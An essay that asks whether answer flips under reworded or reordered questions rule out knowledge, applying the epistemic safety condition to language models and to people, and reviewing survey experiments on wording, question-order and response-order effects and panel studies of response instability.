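# Human framing and question-wording effects as a yardstick for standards of AI knowledge

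## What must a belief survive to count as knowledge?

People sometimes change their answer to a question when it is worded differently, when another question comes first, or when the same facts are framed in another way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, do this too. A model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when a user rephrases it. A flip is a change in one respondent's answer, whether a person's or a model's, between two versions of a question. Flips matter to epistemology, the study of knowledge, because many philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Some people conclude from these flips that language models do not know the answers they give. The same reasoning, applied to people, casts doubt on much of what they are normally thought to know, such as their address or their country's capital.

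Knowledge takes more than true belief, because a belief can be true by luck. Bertrand Russell gave the standard example in 1948. A woman looks at a clock at noon and it reads noon, but it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right, but she does not know that it is noon. Edmund Gettier made the point famous in 1963 with cases of justified true belief without knowledge. Some philosophers responded by demanding better justification. Others, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* recounts, looked for a separate condition that would rule out luck directly.

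One such condition starts from how easily the woman could have been wrong. Had she looked ten minutes earlier, she would have believed it was noon when it was not. The safety condition is the requirement that a known belief could not easily have been false, given the way the believer formed it. Two terms make this more exact. A nearby case is a situation that could easily have arisen, like the glance ten minutes earlier. The basis is the way the believer formed the belief, here by reading that clock. Then:

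> S knows p only if, in all or nearly all nearby cases where S forms a belief about p on the same basis, that belief is true.

The condition has two versions, depending on whether the belief must be true in "all" or "nearly all" nearby cases. Let e be the share of false beliefs among the nearby cases in which S forms a belief on p on the same basis. The strict standard requires e to be zero and counts every fair rewording of a question as a nearby case. A graded standard allows a small e, or gives errors less weight the more distant the cases are. Both versions state a necessary condition for knowledge, not a sufficient one.

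Having no belief at all does no harm. The encyclopedia's example is a man who sees a car coming down the road. He might easily have turned his head to watch a squirrel and formed no belief about the car, and he knows about the car all the same. (An older rival, the sensitivity condition, concerns instead whether S would give up the belief if it were false.)

### Three versions of the condition

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard are the best-known defenders of safety, though they word it differently. Sosa's 1999 version is the conditional "If S were to believe P, P would be true." On his reading of such conditionals, S does not know P if there is even one nearby case in which S believes P falsely. Williamson's 2000 version is "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case", and he also allows no error. Someone who looks at a tall tree and correctly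 judges its height to the inch does not know that height, because he could easily have made the same judgement of a tree one inch taller.

Pritchard's standard is more lenient. He requires a belief to be true in all the very close cases, but only in most of the other nearby ones. He bases this graded standard on the idea that luck comes in degrees. For example, a man whom a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than a man whom the sniper misses by a metre.

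Another difference is which false beliefs count against knowledge, and it is probably the most important one for flips. Suppose a person believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Canberra is the capital in every situation that could easily have arisen, so whenever she believes this she is right. If another wording had led her to say "Sydney", she would have believed a different proposition, and a false one. Sosa's conditional, read literally, does not rule that out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with arithmetic. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and it lands on the first, which happens to be true. That belief could not have been false, yet the coin-tosser clearly does not know it. Williamson and Pritchard deal with this by also counting false beliefs in other propositions that the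 same method could easily have produced. The phrase "a belief on p" in the formula follows them, so whatever S believes in answer to the question in the nearby case must be true. Drawing a conclusion from flips requires the condition in this wider form.

Being safe from error is also different from being right most of the time. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Although it is reliable, nobody should trust it. His example for knowledge is a lottery. A ticket-holder who concludes from the long odds that she has lost is almost certainly right, but she does not know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, even though newspapers misprint things more often than any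 one ticket wins. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, likewise holds that safety depends on what could easily happen and has a different structure from probability. A man hit by a bullet was not safe from it, however small the risk had been. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio (2009), in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, explore a similar way to reconcile knowledge with chance, in which someone can know something even though their belief had some objective chance of being false.

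The newspaper example is less secure than it looks. According to an objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typesetting glitch might take less of a change to the world than seven lottery balls landing on one's numbers. If closeness means how little would have to change, newspaper readers know less than Pritchard thinks. Closeness also matters when reading any figure for flips. Getting 2% of rewordings wrong does not settle whether a respondent's belief is safe. On a strict version of safety, that depends on whether the respondent could easily have met those wordings.

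### Why the basis stays fixed

Philosophers count a possible error against a belief only if it comes from the method the person actually used, because otherwise nobody would know much. For example, a man reads the time off a working clock. He could easily have left the house without looking at it and guessed from the light, and his guess might have been half an hour out. It would be odd if that possible mistake meant he didn't know the time after reading the clock.

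How finely to divide methods is an old difficulty that epistemologists call the generality problem. Suppose someone sees a pencil on a desk close up, then walks slowly backwards until it is a blur and she can only guess about it. If "looking at the pencil" is one method throughout, her bad guesses from across the room undermine what she knew at the desk, which seems wrong. Williamson therefore divides methods very finely, using differences that the believer may be unable to detect. On his view, inferring from a ring that one person is married and inferring the same about another person are different methods if only one of the two wears her ring reliably. Robert Nozick, who proposed the sensitivity condition, held that methods differ only if the believer could notice the difference. Pritchard rejects this because people are often mistaken about which method they are using.

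The basis of an answer can be defined too narrowly or too broadly. If every wording of a question has its own basis, changing an answer when the question is reworded never counts against knowledge, and a respondent could be said to know an answer that they give to only one exact wording. If the basis is just "answering questions", a mistake about anything threatens the respondent's claim to know any of the answers they got right. A sensible basis is presumably somewhere in between, such as recalling what one has learned about Australia, but the safety condition doesn't specify how broad it should be. Anyone who defines the basis differently for people and for models needs to justify the difference.

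### A reworded question as a nearby case

The wording of a question is usually accidental. A quizmaster, a teacher or a chatbot user could easily have phrased it differently, and the facts about Australia would have been the same. So a rewording looks like a good candidate for a nearby case, about as good as the glance at the clock ten minutes earlier, because it requires no unusual circumstances.

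A fair rewording has to ask for the same information. "Name an Australian capital" is not a fair rewording of "What is the capital of Australia?", because Sydney, the capital of New South Wales, would be a correct answer. Researchers can miss subtler changes even when they are looking for them. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests for models, reports an example from a question about which two terms describe weather. A paraphrase turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a clause about how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. The human checkers objected that the question had asked for *terms*, and the paraphrase no longer gave any.

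Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases more carefully than most. They had a language model write several paraphrases of each question and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program checked that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. When people examined about 1,250 pairs, agreement ranged from 92% to 98% depending on the dataset, and a stricter check with several judges left the conclusions unchanged. These are good results, but even a few bad paraphrases can matter for a strict standard. If a question had five paraphrases, each with an independent 5% chance of a changed meaning, about 23% of questions would have at least one such paraphrase. Not every change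 in meaning changes the correct answer, so the effect on the results should be smaller.

Their scoring contains a version of the philosophical dispute. They report the share of questions that a model gets right in *at least one* wording, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on its latent knowledge, and the share it gets right in *every* wording, which they call its reliable capability. The second measure is close to the strict standard. The first is still useful, because a model that is right in one wording may well have the fact stored and fail to retrieve it in others. But on its own it cannot separate knowledge from luck, since even a stopped clock is right twice a day. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) criticizes more general inconsistencies and gaps in how research on language models uses the word "knowledge", compared with epistemologists' definitions.

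In this invented example, a person and a small language model each answer one question in three wordings. Each answer is the one they would have given if they had seen only that wording.

| Wording | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra |
| Which Australian city is the national capital? | Sydney | Canberra |
| Australia has its capital in which city? | Canberra | Sydney |

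Suppose both meet only the top wording and correctly answer "Canberra". On the strict standard, neither knows this, because each would have been wrong under a wording the asker could just as easily have used. On a graded standard, it depends on the share of fair wordings that produce errors. One error in three is a lot, but the share would fall below 2% if fifty more fair rewordings produced no further errors. Pritchard's more lenient version helps little here, because it permits errors only in cases that are not very close, and it is hard to see what would make the middle wording remote from the top one. A rare or convoluted phrasing might arguably be more remote, but these are three plain questions.

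The person could argue that her error does not count because it had a different basis from her correct answer. Perhaps the top wording made her remember a school lesson, while the words "Australian city" made her blurt out the first Australian city that came to mind. Something similar may be true of the model, if one wording leads its internal processing to the stored fact and another leads it to the city that most often appears near the word "Australia". Neither the person nor the model is in a good position to tell whether this happened.

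If either of them had replied "I'm not sure" to the wording they got wrong, there would be no false belief in that case and the safety condition would be met. Published measures of inconsistency do not always separate declining to answer from answering wrongly. Faghih and colleagues sort answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and count a set of paraphrases as unstable if it receives two different labels, so a model that answers one wording and declines another is counted together with one that contradicts itself. Their headline figure, that up to 47% of sets contain conflicting results, therefore does not estimate how many correct answers are unsafe.

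### The parity argument

The example generalises into an argument about models and people together, the parity argument:

1. S knows the answer to a question only if S's answer is true in every nearby case in which S answers on the same basis.
2. Fair rewordings of a question are nearby cases, and S answers them on the same basis.
3. For many questions that models answer correctly, there is a fair rewording that they answer wrongly.
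4. So models do not know the answers to those questions.
5. For many questions that people answer correctly, including questions of ordinary knowledge, there is a fair rewording that they answer wrongly.
6. So people do not know the answers to those questions either.

Premises 3 and 5 are empirical claims, so researchers have to measure whether and how widely they hold. The other premises are philosophical. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a changed answer means a changed belief. Safety is a condition on beliefs, but premise 1 as written is about answers, so this assumption needs further argument.

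Readers can use the argument in two opposite ways. One reader finds the strict standard and the premise about rewordings compelling, sees that people flip as models do, and concludes that neither knows. Another is surer that people know their country's capital than of any principle in epistemology. She reasons that since people know such things and still flip, either the standard is too strict or a rewording is not always a nearby case on the same basis. If she rejects either premise, the argument that models lack knowledge fails. This doesn't show that models know anything, and other reasons for denying it may remain, including the fact that some philosophers doubt that models have beliefs at all.

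The sceptical reader's position is stronger than it may sound. Safety's defenders have long presented it as protection against scepticism. They say a person can know that she has hands because a world in which she is a brain in a vat, fed with illusions, is far off or involves a different way of forming beliefs. This reply does not cover rewordings, which happen all the time and do not change how a person forms beliefs. The second reader can answer that a standard meant to secure ordinary knowledge must be mistaken somewhere if it rules that knowledge out. A more drastic response is to drop the safety condition, as Comesaña proposed in 2005 when he argued that some knowledge is unsafe.

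A third position is that flips rule out knowledge in models but not in people. One way to defend it is to reject premise 5 for ordinary facts. The woman who says "Sydney" in one wording has lost, at most, her claim to know Australia's capital, and nobody has shown that any wording would make her get her own address wrong. Her mistake would cast doubt on whether she knows her address only if "answering from memory" were a single basis for both answers, which is the coarse division that seemed too harsh earlier. Another way is to argue that models' errors differ in kind from people's, as Pritchard does in calling generative AI reliable but unsafe.

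The safety condition may not settle this alone. Williamson accepts that it is circular, because whether two cases are similar enough depends in part on whether we are already inclined to say that the person knows. He also warns against using safety as a recipe for deciding individual cases. Someone who starts out thinking that people know and models do not will therefore tend to treat a wording that leads a person astray as a remote case and one that leads a model astray as a close case, and the condition itself gives them no reason to reconsider.

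## How far do survey answers shift with wording and order?

The parity argument depends on the claim that many questions people answer correctly have a fair rewording they would get wrong. Survey researchers have the longest record of putting the same question to people in different ways. They did this because a poll is of little use if its result depends on an accident of phrasing.

A difference between two ordinary polls doesn't prove that question wording or order caused it. In January 1995, 20% of respondents to a CBS News poll had a favourable opinion of Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the US Senate. In February, 40% of those asked the same question did. The question followed several about Bill Clinton, the Democratic president, in January, but one about Pat Buchanan, a conservative commentator, in February. CBS News attributed the rise to this change in the preceding questions. That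 may be right, but a month of news had also passed, and the two polls interviewed different people.

A split ballot removes this doubt by dividing one sample at random into two groups and giving each a different version of the question at the same time. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would allow, the version must be the cause. With about 500 people in each group, a common size, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

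### Which question comes first

In the most famous order effect, from 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news home, and 37% said yes. Among people first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. The usual explanation is that people who have just claimed a right for their own side feel obliged to grant it to the other. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) recount the experiment in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose 1981 book is the classic collection of such experiments, repeated it in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect.

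In their best-known example, from 1979, Schuman and Presser asked roughly 300 Americans whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to obtain a legal abortion. When this question came first, 60.7% said yes. When it followed a question about abortion where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48.1% said yes. Support for abortion in the case of a defect was about the same in both positions (84% and 83%).

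Stark and colleagues put these two questions to 14 samples in 12 countries between 2013 and 2015. Support for the woman who wants no more children fell in 13 of the 14 samples when her question came second, and the fall was statistically significant in 12. Those 12 falls ranged from 3.4 points in Sweden to 20.8 points in one of two German samples. Support fell by 10.2 and 5.5 points in the two American samples, though the smaller fall was not quite significant. Japan showed no effect. The effect is real and has lasted 35 years, but nobody has a good explanation for it. Both standard explanations require people to find a birth defect a better reason for an abortion than wanting no more children, yet the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people accepted the two reasons about equally often.

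Their other experiment repeated two questions from 1947, one on whether labour unions should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat candidates and one on whether businesses should. In 1947, 13% of Americans said yes for businesses when that question came first, and 24% did when it followed the one about unions. The share saying yes for unions fell from 23% to 16% when that question came second. In the 2014 American sample, the shifts went the same way but were only about five points each. Elsewhere, the effect appeared in most of the samples where people favoured one group over the other, and in none of the four where they did not. Education made no consistent difference.

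In the same study, Stark and colleagues compared countries' levels of support when a question came first with their levels when it came second. The correlations for the four questions were between 0.91 and 0.99, so either order would give nearly the same ranking of countries, though this doesn't show that individuals' answers are stable.

Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, reviewed four kinds of order effect in Gallup polls. The most cited example comes from September 1997, when Gallup asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton was "honest and trustworthy" and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. For Clinton, 50% said yes when he came first and 57% when he came after Gore. For Gore, 68% said yes when he came first and 60% when he came after Clinton. The gap between them was 18 points when each man came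 first and 3 points when each came second.

Other pairs moved apart, or rose or fell together. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the full answers for Moore's four pairs. They leave out people with no opinion, which is why their shares for Clinton and Gore are higher:

| Gallup question | Yes when first | Yes when second |
|---|---|---|
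| Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy (1997) | 53% | 59% |
| Al Gore is honest and trustworthy | 76% | 67% |
| Newt Gingrich is honest and trustworthy (1995) | 48% | 41% |
| Bob Dole is honest and trustworthy | 69% | 71% |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people (1996) | 42% | 54% |
| Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame (1999) | 66% | 54% |
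| Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible | 48% | 36% |

The baseball pair is not a clean test of question order, because interviewers read some background about each player's gambling scandal before asking about him. People asked about Jackson second had already heard about Rose's offence and answered the question about him.

These examples are famous partly because they showed effects, and researchers had chosen the question pairs expecting them to interact. Searches of whole surveys find far fewer effects. *Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (Smith 1988) compared answers across random thirds of that American survey's sample, which had begun to receive partly different sets of questions. The comparison covered 502 variables in 1988 and 442 in 1989. After Smith allowed for the survey's sampling design, about 3% differed significantly, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. He then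 checked each candidate against other years and judged 11 or 12 to be real order effects. Schuman and Presser had earlier searched 113 attitude questions in a 1971 Detroit survey and found eight significant differences, about two more than expected by chance. They thought three were real.

Each third in Smith's comparison had only about 500 people, so he would have missed many shifts of two or three points. Even so, earlier questions probably do not shift the answers to an ordinary question in an ordinary survey by ten points.

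### Which option comes first, and which words

Interviewers also have to read out the possible answers in some order. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, pooled 548 split-ballot experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000, all on questions with two options. A 2005 draft of the paper includes an example about Ken Starr, who was investigating President Clinton. Half the respondents heard "fire Starr and appoint another independent counsel" before "allow Starr to continue his investigations", and half heard the reverse.

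On average, an option gained 2.19 points from being read last. Answers shifted significantly towards the last option in 19.2% of the experiments and towards the first in 1.8%. Chance would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so only the tendency to favour the last option looks real. That tendency was stronger when the question or the options were hard to follow. These 548 experiments are the largest body of evidence on survey order, and probably the least selective, because Holbrook and colleagues included every suitable Gallup experiment from those years. Two points is therefore a better guess than ten for the effect of option order on a typical poll question.

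Options at the top of a printed list have an advantage. Miller and Krosnick (1998) analysed 118 races in Ohio's 1992 elections and found reliable effects of name order in 48% of them. Nearly all favoured the candidate listed first, by 2.5 percent on average. The effects were stronger where voters had less information, either because the ballot did not show the candidates' parties or because the race had received little publicity. Some of the shift in surveys may come from people who barely read the question. Pew Research Center (2026) used response order effects as one of its three measures of data quality when it tested ways to remove bogus respondents from an online survey of 11,114 Americans.

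Changes of wording can produce larger shifts. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Among those with an opinion, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Not allowing a speech and forbidding it are the same in practice, so about a fifth of the public seemed to favor or oppose the restriction depending on the wording. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found many more people unwilling to allow the speeches than willing to forbid them. "Forbid" does sound harsher, so one could reasonably object that the two questions are not quite equivalent.

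Shaeffer, Langer and Merkle describe a small wording change that lowered support for a law. When the words "or do you oppose such a law" were added to a question that already asked about favouring it, support fell from 38.3% to 29.4%. Some people also tend to agree with whatever they are asked. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* re-examines an experiment in which respondents got opposite versions of yes-or-no questions about conspiracy theories. The tendency to agree could raise the estimated number of believers in some of the theories by 50% or more.

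The largest shift comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Of 152 students, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students chose between the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option, although saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

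In 2014 the Many Labs project, a joint effort by psychologists to repeat well-known experiments, tried the problem on 36 samples with more than 6,000 people in total. The framing effect appeared again, at about half its original size. David Mandel has suggested that the two descriptions don't give the same facts, because people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which leaves open that more may live. If so, some of the change in choices is a sensible response to a change in meaning. Other researchers dispute his interpretation.

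### A regularity in order effects

The effects in Moore's polls look haphazard, with shares that rise, fall, converge and separate. Wang and Busemeyer predicted that one quantity should nevertheless stay the same. Take the people who say yes to one question of a pair and no to the other. Their share of the sample should not depend on the order:

> p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

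They named this the QQ equality, after their "quantum question order model". In the Clinton and Gore poll, 22.1% gave different answers to the two questions when Clinton came first and 22.5% did when Gore came first. The share who trusted both men rose from 49.0% with Clinton first to 56.3% with Gore first, while the share who trusted neither fell from 28.9% to 21.3%. Nearly all of the order effect was a shift from trusting neither to trusting both.

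The prediction comes from the rules of probability that physicists use in quantum theory. Wang and Busemeyer represent a person's beliefs as a vector S of length 1. Each answer to a question corresponds to a line, plane or larger subspace. The probability of giving that answer is the squared length of the vector's projection onto that subspace. Once the person has answered, the projection, stretched back to length 1, becomes the new S, so the second question starts from a different state than it would have if it had come first. This is how the model produces order effects. To get the equality, let A and B be the projections for saying yes to each question, and I the operation that leaves a vector unchanged. The probability of giving the same answer to both then works out as

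> ⟨S, (I − A − B + AB + BA) S⟩

Swapping A and B doesn't change this expression, so the chance of two matching answers is the same in both orders. The model has no parameters that can be adjusted to make this prediction fit the data, so it is an unusually strict test for psychology.

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on Moore's four pairs and two laboratory experiments of their own, and it held in five of the six data sets. The baseball pair violated it by 15 points, which shows that real data can fail the test. They argue that this pair should fail, since the equality holds only if nothing except the previous answer changes the context of the second question. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) examined 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and found strong support for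 the equality. According to Inside Science, four of these were Gallup polls and 66 came from the Pew Research Center, from 2001 to 2011. *Does the coexistence of literal and figurative meanings in metaphor comprehension* (2023) reports a similar pattern in 949 responses about metaphors, and a 2026 review, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, counts the equality as corroborated in tasks on attitudes, perception and memory.

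The regularity looks solid, but it is less clear that it supports the quantum model in particular. Wang and Busemeyer point out that standard Bayesian and Markov models, which use classical probability, do not in general predict it, though David Kellen and colleagues argued in 2018 that some classical models can. For the parity argument, it matters more that the equality does not count flips. A person flips if her answer about Clinton changes when the Gore question comes first. Trusting Gore and distrusting Clinton is not a flip, because those are answers to different questions.

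### How many people would flip?

When Clinton's share goes from 50% to 57% in a split ballot, at least 7% of people would have answered the two versions differently. The actual figure could be higher, but a split ballot can't measure it because each person answers only one version.

The possible range for the share of people who flip follows from arithmetic. Suppose each person has an answer they would give to each version. Let a be the share who would say yes only to version 1, b only to version 2, c to both, and d to neither. Then the share who would say yes to version 1 is p1 = a + c, the share who would say yes to version 2 is p2 = b + c, and the share who flip is a + b.

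Subtracting the two shares gives p1 − p2 = a − b. The flips, a + b, must be at least as large as this difference, whichever way it goes. Adding them gives a + b = p1 + p2 − 2c, which is at most p1 + p2. The same sum for people who do not say yes gives a + b = 2 − p1 − p2 − 2d, which is at most 2 − p1 − p2. Therefore:

> |p1 − p2| ≤ share who flip ≤ the smaller of p1 + p2 and 2 − p1 − p2

For Clinton, p1 is 0.50 and p2 is 0.57. The lower limit is 0.07, and the upper limit is the smaller of 1.07 and 0.93. Between 7% and 93% of people would have changed their answer about Clinton. Both extremes fit the poll exactly:

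| Would say Clinton is honest | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| In both orders | 50% | 7% |
| In neither order | 43% | 0% |
| Only if asked about him first | 0% | 43% |
| Only if asked about him after Gore | 7% | 50% |
| **Share who flip** | **7%** | **93%** |

For Gore, with 68% and 60% answering "yes", the share of people whose answers would flip could be anywhere from 8% to 72%. "No" here includes having no opinion, so some of these flips would be between "yes" and no opinion. Leaving out people with no opinion gives a range of 9% to 57%.

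The limits are also calculated as if the two shares were exact, although they come from samples of about 500. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) treats the differences in all of Moore's pairs as too large to be due to chance. Gore's eight-point difference clearly is, but Clinton's seven-point difference is only just large enough. If Clinton's true difference were about one point, the lower limit would be about 1%.

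The range is wider when people divide more evenly. In the disease problem, 72% of students chose the sure option under one wording and 22% under the other, so between 50% and 94% would have flipped if asked both. In Sweden, 93.4% supported the married woman's right to an abortion when her question came first and 90.0% when it came second, so between 3.4% and 16.6% would have flipped. Few people can flip when nearly everyone gives the same answer to both versions. If 99% of people named their country's capital correctly in each of two wordings, at most 2% could be right in one and wrong in the other.

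Where the true number of people whose answers would change lies within the range depends on whether people move in opposite directions, because opposite moves cancel in the totals. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, warns that the net change may understate that number. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, offers evidence of such cancelling. He tested whether asking first about alienation, such as whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, reduces confidence in major companies. Among people who agreed with three of the six alienation statements, putting the statements first cut the share with a great deal of confidence from 33% to 10%. Among people who agreed with none, the share was higher with the statements first, at 51.5% against 40%. Smith concludes that the gross effect across individuals is substantially greater than the net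 effect. That is plausible, but only 68 people in one order and 40 in the other agreed with none of the statements, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The direct way to count flips is to give the same person both versions, but Krosnick explains that survey researchers mostly avoid this for two reasons. People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which makes flips look rarer than they are. They may also wonder why the interviewer is asking again and look for a difference in meaning, which makes flips look more common. He cites evidence that people forget a question within 20 minutes, though he doubts that one interval fits every topic. He strongly prefers the split ballot for his own purposes, because he wants to evaluate questions and does not need to know which respondents would have answered differently.

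Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 participants for an opinion on one issue, then on a related issue, then on the original one again, for 12 sets of issues. The quantum model predicts that people will repeat their answer when asked the same question twice in a row, but may not if a related question comes in between. They report that the results support the model. This design can reveal changes in individual answers, but it cannot attribute every change to the question in between, because some people answer an identical question differently when asked again later. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate*, a trade-press report on work by Jenke and King, puts this response instability at 23%. Any study that counts changed answers between two wordings therefore needs a comparison group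 that gets the same wording twice.

### Opinions and knowledge

Even a reliable count of flips on these questions would not be enough to support the parity argument, because most of the questions ask for an opinion or a preference, and safety is a condition on beliefs that could be false. In the disease problem, neither programme is true or false. It is not obvious that a person can know whether Pete Rose should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, or be wrong about it in the way she can be wrong about the capital of Australia. If there are moral truths, the abortion question may have a correct answer, and flips on it would then bear on moral knowledge, which philosophers have debated separately.

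When question order changes survey answers, the percentages in a split ballot don't show whether it changed respondents' opinions or only their reports of them. Suppose a woman would say yes to a question about abortion in one order and no in the other. If the earlier question changed her opinion, each answer would be a true report of what she thought at the time, and she would not have been wrong about her own opinion. If it changed only her report, one of the two answers would be false.

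A few of the questions do have true answers, such as whether many white Americans disliked black Americans in 1996 or whether a conspiracy theory is true. But few people would have said that Gallup's respondents knew how widespread racial dislike was, since most of them were estimating the feelings of millions of strangers. Flips on such a question therefore don't count against any knowledge they were thought to have. The parity argument's claim about people requires flips from right answers to wrong ones on matters that people are normally said to know, and these experiments did not ask about such matters.

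## Do answers to factual questions flip too?

A person may correctly say one month that an atom is larger than an electron and say the opposite the next. The simplest way to look for such changes is a panel survey, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions weeks or months apart.

A panel keeps the wording fixed, so it measures response instability, not flips between wordings. It is still relevant to the safety condition, because a pollster who calls in August could easily have called in June, when the person would have had roughly the same memory to draw on. Her June answer therefore looks like an answer in a nearby case. It would also be surprising if rewording the question steadied an answer that varies even when the wording stays the same.

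### The same question, weeks or months later

Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, used five panel surveys on American politics, science and the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether people who endorse falsehoods in surveys firmly believe them. He compared their answers with those of people who got the same questions right, and the right answers are more useful for the parity argument.

In the first survey, 1,749 people said which of four things the US government spends least on: foreign aid, national defence, Medicare (health insurance, mainly for older people) or Social Security (mainly pensions). The correct answer is foreign aid, which 28.4% chose in the first round and 29.1% chose one to three weeks later. Only 65.1% of the people who were right the first time chose foreign aid again, and only 48.6% of those who were wrong repeated their answer. That works out to about 10% of the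 whole sample going from right to wrong and about 11% from wrong to right. Including the people who moved from one wrong answer to another, some 47% changed their answer, while the share who were right changed by less than a point. A split ballot cannot detect changes that cancel out like this.

A third of the people who answered correctly did not repeat the right answer when asked again within three weeks, but many of them probably never knew it. Blind guessing among four options gives 25% right, not far below the sample's score. Respondents also rated how certain they were. The more certain they were, the more likely they were to repeat a right answer, but they repeated wrong answers about half the time at every level of certainty.

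In the other four surveys Graham used a finer scale. Nearly all the questions had two possible answers, and respondents gave their certainty as a percentage from 50 (a pure guess) to 100. From the second round he calculated how strongly each person still believed their *first* answer. If c is the person's certainty the second time, as a proportion, then:

> belief in the first answer = c, if they give the same answer again
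>
> belief in the first answer = 1 − c, if they switch

One Republican respondent, for example, was 87% certain that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that there would have been no controversy if he had. A year later the same respondent was 75% certain that Obama *had* released it, so belief in the first answer had dropped from 87% to 25%.

| Type of question | First answer | Certainty in first round | Belief in that answer in second round |
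|---|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge | Right | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Political knowledge | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Political controversies | Right | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Political controversies | Wrong | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Science knowledge | Right | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Science knowledge | Wrong | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The political knowledge questions covered facts such as which party controlled the House of Representatives. The science figures come from the first of two surveys on topics such as lasers, antibiotics and radioactivity. Blind guessing would produce a value of 0.5 in the last column, so the typical wrong answer was only a little better than a guess, while right answers lost much less.

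Right answers that people gave with complete certainty were the steadiest. In the second round, these people's average belief in their first answer was still 0.98 on political knowledge and 0.955 on science knowledge. Among people who were completely certain of a *wrong* answer to a controversial science question, average belief in that answer fell to 0.77.

These averages don't show how many people switched, but they do limit the number. Anyone who switches has a belief of at most 0.5 in their first answer. If a share f of people switch, the average cannot be higher than 1 − f/2, even if everyone else stays completely certain. So:

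> share who switch ≤ 2 × (1 − average belief)

That gives at most 4% for the certain right answers on political knowledge and at most 9% for those on science. The real shares could be much lower, since people who repeat their answer with 95% certainty also lower the average. For all right answers on science, however certain the person was, the limit is about 30%.

Graham considered several ways the gap between right and wrong answers could be an artefact. People might have looked up the answers, so he asked them to promise not to and included ways to detect it. They might also have learned the truth between rounds or given false answers out of party loyalty, so in two of the panels he measured belief a second time within one survey. He did this by letting people choose between a ticket that won if their answer was correct and a ticket with a fixed chance of winning, such as 8 in 10. Right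 answers were still generally steadier. The pattern also held for people with more and less education, for older and younger people, and when he compared different answers from the same person. His respondents came from online panels, so I would not rely on the exact percentages as estimates for the general public.

On one question, though, people who were completely certain of the wrong answer held on to it better than people who had answered correctly. Early in 2020 many people claimed that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency. It had proposed cuts but then signed an increase. Among people who correctly said that there had been no cut, average belief in that answer fell to 0.53 in the second round. Most of them had apparently picked between the two options without much idea. Among people who had been completely certain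 that there had been a cut, average belief in that answer was 0.86 in the second round.

### What the answer options do to a score

The number of options matters because it determines how often a guess is right. Suppose a share k of people know a fact and always give it, and everyone else guesses at random among m options. The share who answer correctly is

> k + (1 − k)/m

and the share who are right the first time and wrong the second time is

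> (1 − k) × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m)

If half of the people know the fact, the same public looks quite different depending on the format:

| Format | Score | Right first, wrong second |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 75% | 12.5% |
| Four options | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Open question that nobody gets right by guessing | 50% | 0% |

If a researcher counted every right answer in the true-or-false version as knowledge, one in six of these supposed knowers would get the answer wrong when asked again. In this model, all of those who switch from right to wrong are guessing.

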